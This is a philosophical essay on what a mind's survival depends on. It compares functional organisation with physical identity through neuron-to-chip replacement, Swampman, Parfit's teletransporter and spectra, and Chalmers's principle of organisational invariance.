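# Which properties must survive for a mind to survive: functional organisation and physical identity compared

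## What a change to a brain keeps and what it loses

To find out what consciousness depends on, philosophers often imagine changing a brain and ask whether the mind would still be there afterwards. They have imagined brains rebuilt in silicon, copied atom by atom, simulated on a computer, or replaced by a giant table of stored responses. Most parties to the debate accept that experience has some sort of physical basis. They disagree about which of a brain's physical properties experience depends on, as the philosopher David Chalmers put it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Functionalists think it depends on how the brain's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of, while biological naturalists think it depends on something in living tissue that ordinary computers lack.

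"Consciousness" and "experience" here both mean phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines it by example. The sting of a pinched hand and a tune hummed silently are conscious, but the visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina is not. There is no agreed definition in terms of measurements or causes and effects, but Schwitzgebel thinks clear examples are enough to identify the topic.

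### One neuron and one chip

The smallest change considered in this literature is the replacement of a single neuron. In Chalmers's version, a silicon chip replaces it. Transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes a response, and other devices convert that response back into electrical and chemical output. The thought experiment assumes that the replacement works perfectly. This is a large assumption, because some philosophers doubt that anything but another neuron could do the whole job.

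When a chip replaces a neuron, the neighbouring cells still receive the same signals at the same moments. The chip takes the neuron's place in the network, and the person goes on talking and walking as before. But the neuron's proteins, its metabolism, the faint electric field around it and its exact mass are lost. Its history is lost too, because the chip came from a factory rather than descending from an embryonic cell. Marvin Minsky, in the section *Individual Identities* of *The Society of Mind*, points out that brain cells sit in a liquid that conducts electricity, so each has at least a small effect on every other. A network of chips would leave out many of those effects.

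A transformation is any change to a brain, real or imagined. Its kept properties are those the system still has afterwards, and its lost properties are those the system no longer has.

What the chip is supposed to keep is functional organisation, and Chalmers gives this a definition in three parts. One specifies a number of components, then a set of possible states for each component, then the dependency relations among them. In symbols, if component i is in state s_i(t) at time t and the input is x(t), the dependency relations are rules of the form

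s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), x(t)),

together with a rule that gives the system's output from the earlier states of its components. The definition leaves open what the components are. The rules also cover states and inputs that never actually occur, so the organisation includes counterfactuals, facts about what the system would have done if things had gone differently.

Under this definition, whether two systems have the same organisation depends on the grain, meaning how finely we divide them into parts and states. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two components, its hemispheres. The brain with one chip in it keeps its organisation at the grain of whole neurons, but not at the grain of ion channels, because the chip has none. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and guesses that the neural level suffices. Two systems are functional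 isomorphs if they have the same organisation at the chosen grain and are in corresponding states. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of the twin who is awake.

Other authors use "isomorph" more loosely. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, describes a "superficial" isomorph, which matches us only in the causal relations we know about through common sense and whatever follows from them. It moans when in pain, for example, but it need not follow the psychological law describing how the smallest noticeable difference in a stimulus grows with intensity. An argument about Chalmers's isomorphs may therefore fail for Block's.

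Block also uses a sleeping pill to distinguish a role from its realizer. The pill has the property of containing something that causes sleep, which is a role. The realizer is a barbiturate in one pill and could be a different drug in another. In the brain case, the neuron and the chip realize the same role but differ in substrate, the material and physical processes in which the organisation exists.

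### Three questions about survival

Whether a change to a brain preserves the mind depends on several questions, including whether the resulting system has any experience at all and whether its experience is of the same kind as before. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and they call the possibility that these are missing "absent qualia". In "inverted qualia", the system has experiences, but they are switched around. For example, a silicon system with the same functional organisation as the original brain might sort colours exactly as the original did, yet have the experience when looking at a tomato that the original had when looking at the sky. An argument against one possibility does not necessarily count against the other.

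A change to a brain also raises the question of whether the resulting system is the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and, Chalmers holds, the same conscious states. But if someone killed Chalmers, he would die even though the twin lived on. Having the same organisation therefore cannot be enough to make someone the same person, even if it is enough to give them the same experience. Conversely, a person in dreamless sleep presumably remains the same person while having no experience.

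### Three meanings of "physically identical"

The rival to functional identity is physical identity, which is also ambiguous. It can mean having the very same particles, having different particles in exactly the same state (a physical duplicate), or having the same kind of physical process. Two people's neurons are physically identical in this last sense because they all fire by letting ions through a membrane, although no two of the cells match in detail.

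| Change | Same particles | Same exact state | Same kind of process | Same functional organisation, neuron by neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving a brain alone for a year | Partly | No | Yes | Roughly |
| Building an atom-for-atom copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping every neuron for a working chip | No | No | No | Yes |
| Putting the brain through a blender | Yes | No | No | No |

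Sameness of particles is a poor candidate for what matters, because a brain put through a blender keeps all its particles and ordinary living replaces many of them. Chalmers mentions the view that a person survives only as exactly the same matter, and adds that perhaps nobody holds it. Requiring exactly the same state is too strict, because no brain stays in one state for long. The remaining candidate is sameness of the kind of process, which serious opponents of functionalism have usually defended. The early identity theorists, who held that pain is a certain brain process, took the identity to hold by natural law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it follows that anything physically able to feel pain must be able to have that same physical-chemical kind of state. But "kind", like "organisation", must be defined at some level of detail, since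 human and octopus neurons are of one kind for some purposes and of different kinds for others.

### Which kept properties have to be there

A change to a brain preserves consciousness only if it keeps every property that consciousness requires. If those properties are together enough for consciousness, any change that keeps them all preserves it. "Requires" here means by the laws of nature. Someone may find it conceivable that an exact replica of a person would not be conscious, and still hold that every such replica in the actual world would be.

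The main theories differ on what a mind requires, and Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, orders them by how much they require. Behaviourists require only the right dispositions to behave. Input-output functionalists require a brain, natural or artificial, whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way, whatever happens in between. Mainstream functionalists also require the right detailed organisation between inputs and outputs. Those Pelczar calls organicists require a living organism.

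Any change to a brain keeps infinitely many properties and loses infinitely many, so the two sets alone don't help us choose which properties matter. Pelczar notes that Pluto exerts a gravitational pull on each of a person's brain cells. Someone who crosses the room changes all those pulls, along with the distance from each brain cell to every other object in the universe, and nobody thinks this puts consciousness at stake. Nor can we show that a transformation is safe by showing that it keeps most properties. Quine (1969) explains that any two things belong together to any number of sets, so counting shared properties requires first deciding what counts as a property. If every set marks a property, a brain has as much in common with a teapot as with its silicon isomorph, because any two of n objects fall together into exactly 2^(n−2) of the 2^n possible sets.

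Even a brain that is left alone loses some of its properties within a second. Chalmers remarks that position and atomic makeup almost certainly change all the time while the functional roles stay the same. Minsky makes a similar point against anyone who would reject a duplicate for its microscopic differences, since by that standard nobody is the same person as a moment ago. So it is not enough to object that a transformation loses something. The objector has to say that the mind cannot survive without the lost property.

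Varying a brain's material while holding its organisation fixed, as these thought experiments do, is an idealisation, because a brain's properties are hard to change one at a time. Rosa Cao gives a small example in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). The brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functional properties, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so nobody could change the colour without changing the function. Similarly, a transformation that keeps the organisation of a whole brain also keeps its behaviour, its speech and (on a functional view of belief) its beliefs. If consciousness survives too, the case does not show which of these properties it depended on.

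### What a verdict would show

Suppose that someone could know for certain how a transformation turned out. The two possible results would not be equally informative.

Replacing every neuron with a chip removes at least five things: the proteins, the metabolism, the electric field, the original mass and the biological history. If consciousness remains, none of these is necessary for it, and neither is anything else that was lost, listed or not. If consciousness disappears, we learn only that the properties kept were not enough and that at least one lost property, perhaps several, was needed. Even if the list of five were complete, the loss of any of 2^5 − 1 = 31 combinations could be responsible. Narrowing these down would require restoring the lost properties separately, for instance by building chips that metabolise, and determining each time whether consciousness was present.

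Replacing one brain cell with a chip removes that cell's metabolism but leaves billions of other metabolising cells. If the person is still conscious afterwards, that cell's metabolism was unnecessary for consciousness, but metabolism in general may still be necessary. Showing that consciousness doesn't require metabolism at all takes a further argument about what happens as more cells are replaced. Chalmers's fading qualia argument is the best-known attempt.

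Something unnecessary can still play a causal role. Block describes two computers that carry out the same computation, one by electricity and the other by the movement of a fluid. The fluid is essential to how its machine works, although the other machine needs none. Likewise, a brain's chemistry might be what produces experience in brains, even if silicon could produce it by another mechanism. In that case, R contains the property of having one mechanism or the other.

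The two verdicts would refute different views. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes computational functionalism as the claim that computations of the right kind are sufficient for consciousness, and biological naturalism as the claim that a living substrate is necessary. A single trustworthy "lost" in a system that performed the right computation would therefore refute computational functionalism, while a single trustworthy "preserved" in a system with nothing living in it would refute biological naturalism. But after a "lost", biological naturalists would still have to identify the missing ingredient, and they disagree about what it is. Godfrey-Smith, in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, proposes electrical oscillations that move across cell membranes in living brains. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for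 AI Consciousness*, formulates a much more general requirement, that by natural law at least, being conscious requires having biological states. Schwitzgebel complains in a 2026 post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, that it is not always clear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it should matter.

It is not even settled whether the property that matters is functional or biological. Pelczar contrasts Block, who thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond function, with Cao, who thinks biology matters only because nothing else could perform the functions. Both could deny that a silicon brain was conscious, Cao because the chips had failed to copy the brain's functional organisation, and Block even if they had copied it perfectly. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in complaints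 that neuroscience pays too much attention to the firing of neurons. Such a complaint may mean that the brain's chemistry matters in itself, or only that the right algorithm involves more than firing.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who says substrate matters has to identify the causal role it plays, and that if another medium can play that role, the difference in substrate is not decisive. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks the substrate matters because of what it does. It has less force against someone who thinks consciousness depends on what the substrate is, since that person denies that the relevant property is a causal role.

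### Why the subject cannot settle it

We know in advance what the person with the chips would say if asked whether they were still conscious. Chalmers chose a grain fine enough to determine behaviour, including speech, so an isomorph of someone who says "I am conscious" says it too. Chalmers accepts that there would be no point in performing the experiment, because the subject would report that nothing had changed, but still expects that such reports would make the functionalist conclusion hard to dispute seriously. Schwitzgebel draws nearly the opposite lesson, that gradual replacement may be precisely when to distrust introspective reports, since the same causes produce the same words whether or not consciousness remains.

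Schwitzgebel looks right about the evidential point. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. If the organisation is the same, the report has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so hearing it should not change one's confidence in either. The report does test whether the surgeons preserved the organisation, since a patient who says that the left half of the room has gone dark is not a functional isomorph.

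Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the difficulty. A theory of consciousness predicts a system's experience from some of the data, typically measurements of its insides. The experimenter infers the experience from other data, typically reports or other behaviour, and the theory fails if the two do not match. Suppose a second system gives the same reports but has different insides. The inferred experience stays the same, so if the theory's prediction changes, the theory is false. Kleiner and Hoel argue that whenever prediction and inference are independent, such a system exists for any theory with even minimal content, so the theory is refuted before anyone runs an experiment. If the theory instead ties experience strictly to report, no mismatch can arise and the theory cannot be refuted. Replacing reports with eye movements or other bodily signs does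 not help, because researchers first have to calibrate those signs against reports.

Their argument assumes that inferences from reports are valid for both the substitute and the original. One can reject that assumption and hold that reports are good evidence in ordinary humans but worthless in a system with an unusual internal structure. The theory then avoids refutation, but it has no evidence from the transformed system. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) instead proves that no such substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. The proof protects those theories from this particular refutation but gives no independent reason to believe them.

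It is not obvious that looking inside a system is a better way to tell whether it is conscious. Block considers a *Star Trek* android that is a superficial isomorph of us, but whose working parts have only those properties in common with our brains that toasters also have. Its behaviour is some reason to think it is conscious. In Block's view, its foreign construction does not justify believing that it is not conscious, and we currently have no conception of what would justify a belief either way. A science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar nervous systems, and it is unclear how its results could extend to a system with none of the physical properties it studied.

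## Copying a brain exactly, particle by particle

An android with unfamiliar insides is hard to judge because it differs from us in many ways at once. An exact copy of a human brain differs from the original only in its matter, location and past. It has the same kinds of cells, chemistry and electrical activity, so nobody can object that it lacks some ingredient of living tissue. If the copy had no experience, or could not count as the same person, one or more of those three differences would have to explain why.

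### Swampman and the teletransporter

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known example of an exact physical copy in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

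Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a teletransporter, a system built to copy people. A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button that started the scan. In a second version, the scanner doesn't destroy the traveller's body but damages the heart, leaving the traveller with a few days to live and able to talk to the replica on Mars.

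| Case | Internal state at first | Matter | Place | Why the copy resembles the original | Original still there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swampman | Same | New | Nearby | Coincidence | No |
| Teletransporter | Same | New | Mars | A machine copied it | No |
| Teletransporter that spares the body | Same | New | Mars | A machine copied it | Yes, for a few days |

If the replica on Mars seems to remember a childhood birthday party, that is because the party left a trace in the traveller's brain and the scanner copied it. Swampman has the same trace, but no party helped cause it. A theory that requires thoughts to have the right causes can deny that Swampman has thoughts while accepting that the replica does.

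### Whether a mind needs a past

Davidson thought that Swampman had no thoughts at first. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he can't mean "house" by the sound "house" because he never learned the word from anyone. Davidson thought Swampman could still come to have a mind, despite his accidental origin, once he had had time to acquire a causal history connecting his words and memories with things in the world.

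Part of Davidson's view is hard to deny, since nobody can remember a party they did not attend, however vivid the impression. Davidson also drew on an argument by Hilary Putnam about two people in the same internal physical state. One learned the word "water" around water, and the other learned it around a different liquid that looks just like it. Putnam concluded that they mean different things by the word. If he is right, what a thought is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head.

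Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks two kinds of past. Davidson learned about houses by dealing with them, and he descended from creatures whose brains natural selection had shaped. Davidson's argument concerns the learning. Millikan thinks the evolutionary past matters too, because it gives organs their purposes. In Millikan's view, an organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye, and an activity without a purpose is not thinking. Selection never favoured Swampman's brain for anything, so it cannot work correctly or incorrectly, and Millikan infers that it thinks neither truly nor falsely. This is a teleological theory of content, meaning that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

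The natural reply is that Swampman could weigh up a change of career and answer questions about it sensibly, which looks like thinking. Millikan answers with an account of what makes a scientific kind. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog because frogs share an ancestry and selection keeps them alike. Swampman resembles us by luck, so what we know about humans gives us no grounds to expect anything of him. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts this as an answer to anyone who offers Swampman as an example of a thinker, though he defends another use of the story.

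But Millikan also grants that Davidson and Swampman belong to a kind defined by their exact inner constitution, and that we can infer many of Swampman's properties from Davidson's. If Davidson's toothache depends only on his inner constitution, Swampman has one too. So the argument about kinds cannot show that Swampman feels nothing unless we already have reason to think that feeling depends on more than inner constitution. Millikan gives such reasons for reference, but a toothache does not obviously refer to anything the way a thought about one's wife does.

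*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends a milder position, on which Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but these are neither true nor false. A hiker could work out the room layout of Davidson's house from a rock that happened to have the same shape, but the rock would not represent the house. Swampman's brain could guide him through the house in the same way. The paper allows that Swampman may have phenomenal states even on a teleological theory, and many people who accept such a theory for belief probably don't want to extend it to phenomenal states.

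### Dretske's extension to experience

In *Experience as Representation*, Fred Dretske starts by claiming that what an experience is like depends entirely on the properties it represents things as having. Someone who sees an orange pumpkin has nothing orange in their head. The orange belongs to what the experience represents, much as dragons can be in a story without being in the paper. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* gives Dretske's definition of representation, on which X represents property F if and only if X has the function of indicating F. Functions come from history. Thoughts get theirs from what an individual has learned, and experiences get theirs from evolution.

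It follows that two biologically identical organisms with different histories could have different experiences, and that Swampman has none. Davidson's Swampman could acquire thoughts by living among people for a while, but on Dretske's account he could never come to feel anything, even pain, because living longer would not give him an evolutionary past.

Dretske reports that some philosophers take this view to be a denial of materialism. He answers that two physically indistinguishable photographs can be pictures of different twins, because which twin a photograph shows is a physical fact about how the photograph came about. This seems right about photographs, and it shows that the view is consistent with materialism. It leaves open whether the feel of a toothache is the same sort of fact.

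There is a reason to doubt that history matters to experience. The past affects what a brain does now only through the traces it has left, and Swampman has every trace. He clutches his jaw because of the same neural activity that would have made Davidson clutch his. If Davidson's activity came with pain and Swampman's did not, the missing pain would make no difference to anything Swampman did. Dretske could accept this too, since a perfect forgery buys the same things as a real banknote. But then the case for thinking that history matters to experience rests entirely on the representational theory, and a reader who finds the result incredible can reject one of the theory's premises. According to Skokowski, Dretske also argues that people can't be aware that they are having an experience of red unless they have the concept of red, and that having a concept depends on things outside the head.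 This may explain why introspection would not reveal a difference due to history, but it is not evidence that there is one.

Michael Tye reaches a similar conclusion in *Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips* (2019) by comparing three imaginary systems. The first is a robot body controlled by a billion people who exchange radio messages in place of neural signals. The second is a person whose neurons have been replaced one by one with silicon chips. The third is a person whose atoms have gradually been replaced with tiny spacecraft that behave exactly like atoms. Tye judges that the first lacks experience and that the other two are conscious. Tye infers that the systems' histories best explain this difference, so function alone is not enough for consciousness.

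This inference depends on how closely the billion people reproduce a brain's organisation. If they make the robot only a superficial isomorph in Block's sense, its detailed psychology differs from that of the others, which could explain the verdict without appeal to history. If they copy the brain neuron by neuron, it is much less clear that the robot lacks experience. Block, replying to Tye, agreed that the robot has no experience, but argued that this is because it lacks the biological mechanisms behind experience. Swampman is a better test of whether history matters than any of Tye's three cases, because he differs from the original person in history but not internally. His case gives good reason to think that history matters to what thoughts are about, but much weaker reason to think that it matters to whether there is any experience.

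### The same particles

Swampman also consists of different matter, but an ordinary brain replaces much of its matter over a lifetime too. Price and colleagues (2010) fed mice a diet containing a heavy isotope of nitrogen and tracked how quickly it entered about 2,500 proteins. Proteins lasted an average of 9 days in the brain and 3 days in the liver. At that rate, only a small share of the molecules of a typical brain protein remain after a month. About half of the water in a human body is also replaced every week or two.

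Not all of the brain's matter is replaced. Savas and colleagues (2012) found that in rats some proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus were still there after a year. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2006) dated neurons in the human neocortex using carbon-14 that nuclear bomb tests had released into the atmosphere, and found that the cells were about as old as the person. The carbon in the neurons' DNA dates largely from around birth. A defender of the same-particles view could therefore say that a person lasts as long as this DNA does. But at about 6.5 picograms per cell, the DNA in 86 billion neurons weighs only a little over half a gram, in a brain of roughly 1.4 kilograms. There is also no independent reason to think it matters which carbon atoms a neuron's DNA contains, as long as the sequence is the same.

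Physics makes the view harder still to state. In quantum mechanics, exchanging two particles of the same type multiplies the mathematical description of a system by +1 or −1, which affects no measurement. There is no further internal fact about which electron is which. One atom came from Davidson's body and another from the tree, but that is a fact about the paths they took. Requiring the same particles therefore means requiring a particular history after all, for the atoms instead of the person.

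### The same state, give or take

If survival required exactly the same brain state, Swampman would meet the requirement when he was created, but an undisturbed brain would fail it from one millisecond to the next. Assuming neurons fire roughly once a second on average, about 86 million of a person's 86 billion neurons fire in any given millisecond, and most of them did not fire in the millisecond before.

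The obvious repair is to allow some tolerance. Let d(a, b) measure the physical difference between brain states a and b, and say that the mind remains if d(a, b) ≤ ε for some small ε. This has a problem with chains, because a series of steps each smaller than ε can lead from any brain to any other. A larger problem is how to define d. One could add up many separate differences, giving each a weight:

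d(a, b) = w₁·|a₁ − b₁| + w₂·|a₂ − b₂| + … + wₙ·|aₙ − bₙ|,

where a₁ might be the position of an atom and a₂ the voltage across a membrane. Nothing in the idea of physical similarity tells us what the weights should be.

We know something about these weights from ordinary cases. Crossing a room moves some 10²⁶ atoms in a person's brain by several metres and does no harm. Injecting an adult with about 150 milligrams of the anaesthetic propofol, only part of which reaches the brain, abolishes consciousness within a minute or so. If every atom's displacement counted equally, the first change would be enormously larger than the second. To get these cases right, we have to give no weight to the brain's location and a great deal to a few molecules on certain receptors.

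The receptors may matter because of how they affect the activity of neurons. A functionalist will agree and say that d should measure differences in functional organisation, while a biological naturalist can say that it should measure differences in a certain kind of electrical or chemical process. Both are now proposing which properties are relevant, and the phrase "physically identical" doesn't settle which of them is right. Exact copies are still a useful case, because a copy that matches in every internal respect matches whatever the right weights are. Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on the brain's internal state should therefore expect Swampman to be conscious.

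### States that nobody can copy

Physics may prevent anyone from making such a copy on purpose. Wootters and Zurek, and independently Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem in 1982. It rules out any machine that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. Suppose that a machine takes a system in state |ψ⟩ and a blank system |0⟩, and leaves both in state |ψ⟩. Suppose that it does the same for another state, |φ⟩. Quantum processes preserve the overlap between two states, a number that is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart perfectly. Before the copying, the overlap of the two possible inputs is ⟨ψ|φ⟩. Afterwards there are two systems in each case, and the overlap is ⟨ψ|φ⟩². So

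⟨ψ|φ⟩ = ⟨ψ|φ⟩²,

which holds only if the overlap is 0 or 1. The machine fails for any pair of states in between.

If the copy has to be exact at the quantum level, the no-cloning theorem rules out a teletransporter in which the traveller steps out of the scanner unchanged and talks to the replica. It does not rule out every teletransporter, since Bennett and colleagues showed in 1993 how to transfer an unknown quantum state to a distant system by a procedure that destroys the state at its source. Nor does it rule out Swampman, because lightning that produces the right state by chance has not copied anything, although nobody could ever check that it had succeeded.

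Digital computers are easy to copy because their designers keep the 0s and 1s well apart from microscopic noise. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay mainly about free will, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether brains have a similarly clean separation. If not, a quantum event too small for any scanner to record without disturbing it might open an ion channel, which might make a neuron fire, which might affect a decision. A copy that matched only the recordable facts could then choose differently from the original. Aaronson also speculates that some of these microscopic states date back to the beginning of the universe and have no known probabilities, so that no one could reliably predict a person's choices even statistically. The proposal does not require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson treats it as an open empirical possibility.

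Even if unclonable states matter to minds in some way, it doesn't follow that experience needs one particular quantum state to last. If it did, experience could hardly last, since Tegmark (2000) estimated that a brain's warm surroundings destroy delicate quantum superpositions in neurons within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Experience might instead need unclonable states of some kind that can influence neural firing. But a replica made of ordinary matter would have such states of its own, so it could be conscious without sharing the original's. Unclonable states look more relevant to whether the replica is the same person, because they would guarantee that nobody could have two exact successors. But this view must still explain why an approximate copy isn't good enough, given that a person's own quantum state doesn't persist from one day to the next.

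### Survival along a spectrum

Even if the replica on Mars is conscious, the traveller dying on Earth may wonder whether that is any comfort. The traveller and the replica can't both be identical with the person who entered the scanner, since they are not identical with each other. Parfit's response was that what matters is having someone in the future whose memories, intentions and character continue one's own, whatever the cause, and not whether that person is identical with oneself. If he is right, being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

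Parfit used three series of imaginary operations to support the claim that identity is unimportant. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) summarises them. In the psychological spectrum, which builds on an example by Bernard Williams, surgeons replace more and more of one person's memories with another's while the brain's matter stays the same. In the physical spectrum, the surgeons replace more and more of the cells with exact duplicates, without changing the person's psychology.

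Parfit's combined spectrum varies both physical and psychological continuity. At one end, surgeons do nothing to Parfit, and at the other they destroy him and build a replica of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty from new matter. In between, they replace some proportion of his cells with cells modelled on hers, so the resulting person has part of his brain and some of his memories, and the rest are like hers. Parfit presumably survives if one per cent of his cells are replaced and clearly doesn't if all of them are, but it is very hard to believe that there is a critical percentage at which replacing a few more cells determines whether he survives. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range the question "Will that person be me?" is empty, because once we know how many cells and memories the person will have from each source, there is nothing left to find out.

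The lack of a believable cut-off between two cases does not show that they are alike. Someone who looked only at the psychological spectrum might argue that memories cannot matter, because no small loss of them could end a person's existence. Someone who looked only at the physical spectrum could make the same argument about cells. But in the combined spectrum, the same reasoning implies that Parfit survives as Greta Garbo, which is absurd.

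All this concerns only survival. Parfit assumes that a conscious person wakes up at every point in the combined spectrum, and the story gives no reason to think that experience is indeterminate in the cases where identity is.

### Fast and slow replacement

Many people who would refuse the teletransporter say they would accept gradual replacement, in which tiny devices take over from neurons a few at a time. Wiley and Koene argue that this preference is a mistake. They compare gradual replacement with scan-and-copy, in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it, scan it and build a new one from the data. They stipulate that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They then connect the two through an intermediate case, in which devices sit beside all the neurons and take over from them at the same instant.

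Instantaneous in-place replacement seems to differ from scan-and-copy only in distance. Corabi and Schneider had objected that in uploading, a person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that in-place replacement involves jumps too, since a device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. They put each jump at about 10 to 100 microns, which adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres across 86 billion neurons, and ask why a few more metres across an operating room should matter. The sum is not very persuasive, because adding up many small jumps doesn't show that anything moved that far. Their better point is that it would be strange for a person to survive one move and die in a slightly longer one when the resulting brains are exactly alike.

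The remaining difference is speed. Surgeons would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to replace a whole brain in 100 days, and about a million every second to do it in a day. Wiley and Koene ask at what rate the patient would start to die. A sharp limit looks arbitrary, and a gradual transition would mean that two identical brains could contain different proportions of the old person and a new one. No measurement on the finished brain could reveal such a difference, so they think we should assume by default that there is none. They would count both procedures as survival, but their main claim is that both deserve the same verdict.

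The combined spectrum shows why the lack of a cut-off is not enough to support this argument's conclusion. Wiley and Koene anticipate this objection and reply that in a puzzle about heaps of sand everyone agrees that the two ends differ, whereas here that is what is in dispute. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the default of treating the two ends alike, and that default is justified only if nobody has an independent reason to treat them differently.

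Peter Unger and Jeff McMahan both hold that survival requires physical continuity. In *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990), Unger argues that people survive only if the physical basis of their core mental capacities, such as the capacity for experience and simple reasoning, continues without a break. He tests views of survival by asking whether someone would, for purely selfish reasons, accept some pain now to spare a future person much worse pain. Most of us would do this for ourselves next week, even if we expected to lose our memories first, but Unger thinks that, on reflection, we would not do it for a replica. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan holds that a person survives only if enough of the same brain continues to exist and can still support consciousness. A brain can stay the same brain while its matter changes, if the change is gradual.

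On McMahan's view, the speed of replacement matters because it affects whether the original organ survives. A heart whose molecules turn over during a year is still the same heart, while a transplant patient has a different one, even if it matches the old one perfectly. No measurement of the resulting heart would show which had happened, but hospital records would. Wiley and Koene's appeal to simplicity works well against a hidden stream of consciousness that breaks when replacement goes too fast, but not against McMahan's view, which adds no hidden property and relies only on an ordinary fact about where an organ came from.

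Surgery gives some reason to prefer McMahan's version of continuity to one that requires unbroken activity. In certain operations on the aorta, surgeons cool patients to around 18 °C and stop the circulation, often until the brain shows no measurable electrical activity. Everyone regards the patients who recover as the same people who went in, even though only their brains, and not their brain activity, continued throughout the operation.

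McMahan and Unger have more trouble explaining why this sort of continuity should matter so much to the patient. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit imagines that surgeons have to replace all of his defective brain cells with sound replicas. They could do it in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of his brain, or they could remove all the old parts before putting in any new ones. The difference is that in the first case each new part spends some time joined to old parts. Parfit could not believe that so much depends on this. On McMahan's view, it can determine whether the patient recovers from the operation or dies in it, although a conscious person with the same brain, atom for atom, wakes up either way.

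## Replacing neurons one at a time with chips

In Parfit's last example, surgeons put living cells back into his head. If they used silicon chips instead, and each chip affected its neighbours exactly as the old neuron had, the brain would keep its causal organisation at the level of neurons but lose its biological material. The Swampman case cannot test whether that material matters, because an exact copy is as much alive as the original. Philosophers usually imagine replacing the neurons one at a time, so that no single step seems large enough to make a difference.

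### From Pylyshyn's chips to Searle's three outcomes

The first version of this thought experiment was a reply to John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. This person understands none of the questions, and Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. He held that brains understand because of what their biology can cause. Saying that two systems run the same program leaves out those biological powers, he writes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

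Zenon Pylyshyn's commentary *The "Causal Power" of Machines* (1980) answered Searle by imagining that someone replaces more and more of your brain cells with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn thought that you would in all likelihood keep talking just as you do now. If Searle were right, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said, and your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make. Savitt's *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply* (1982) gave the neurons' work to a demon, and Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) gave it to tiny people. So the puzzle arises for anything that can take a neuron's place and pass on the right signals, not just for silicon chips.

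In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three ways the operation might turn out. First, the chips might reproduce both the patient's mind and his behaviour. Second, the patient's experience might shrink to nothing while his behaviour stayed the same. In this version, a doctor holds up a red object and the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees something red. Third, the patient's mind might survive intact while he gradually lost control of his body, until the doctors took him for brain-dead. Searle thought that all three were conceivable and that what silicon can cause is an empirical question.

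If the chips leave the patient paralysed, they have failed to send the signals that the neurons sent, so the organisation has changed. Chalmers sets this case aside for that reason. The disagreement is about the other two cases, in which the chips reproduce every effect the neurons had on one another.

### What organisational invariance claims

Chalmers defends the first outcome. His principle of organisational invariance holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. If O(S) is the organisation of a system S, including the states its components are in, and E(S) is what its experience is like, then for any conscious S,

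if O(S) = O(S′), then E(S) = E(S′).

Under the principle, systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience, but a creature with a very different organisation could also have an experience like ours. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a silicon system could have the same functional organisation as a brain, so Cao could accept it and add that it never applies to silicon.

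Chalmers also means the principle only as a law of nature, and does not claim that experience is nothing more than organisation. He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. A property dualist, who thinks that experience is something over and above the physical, can accept it as readily as a physicalist can. The principle also does not specify which kinds of organisation give rise to experience. Given that some brains are conscious, it implies that their isomorphs are too.

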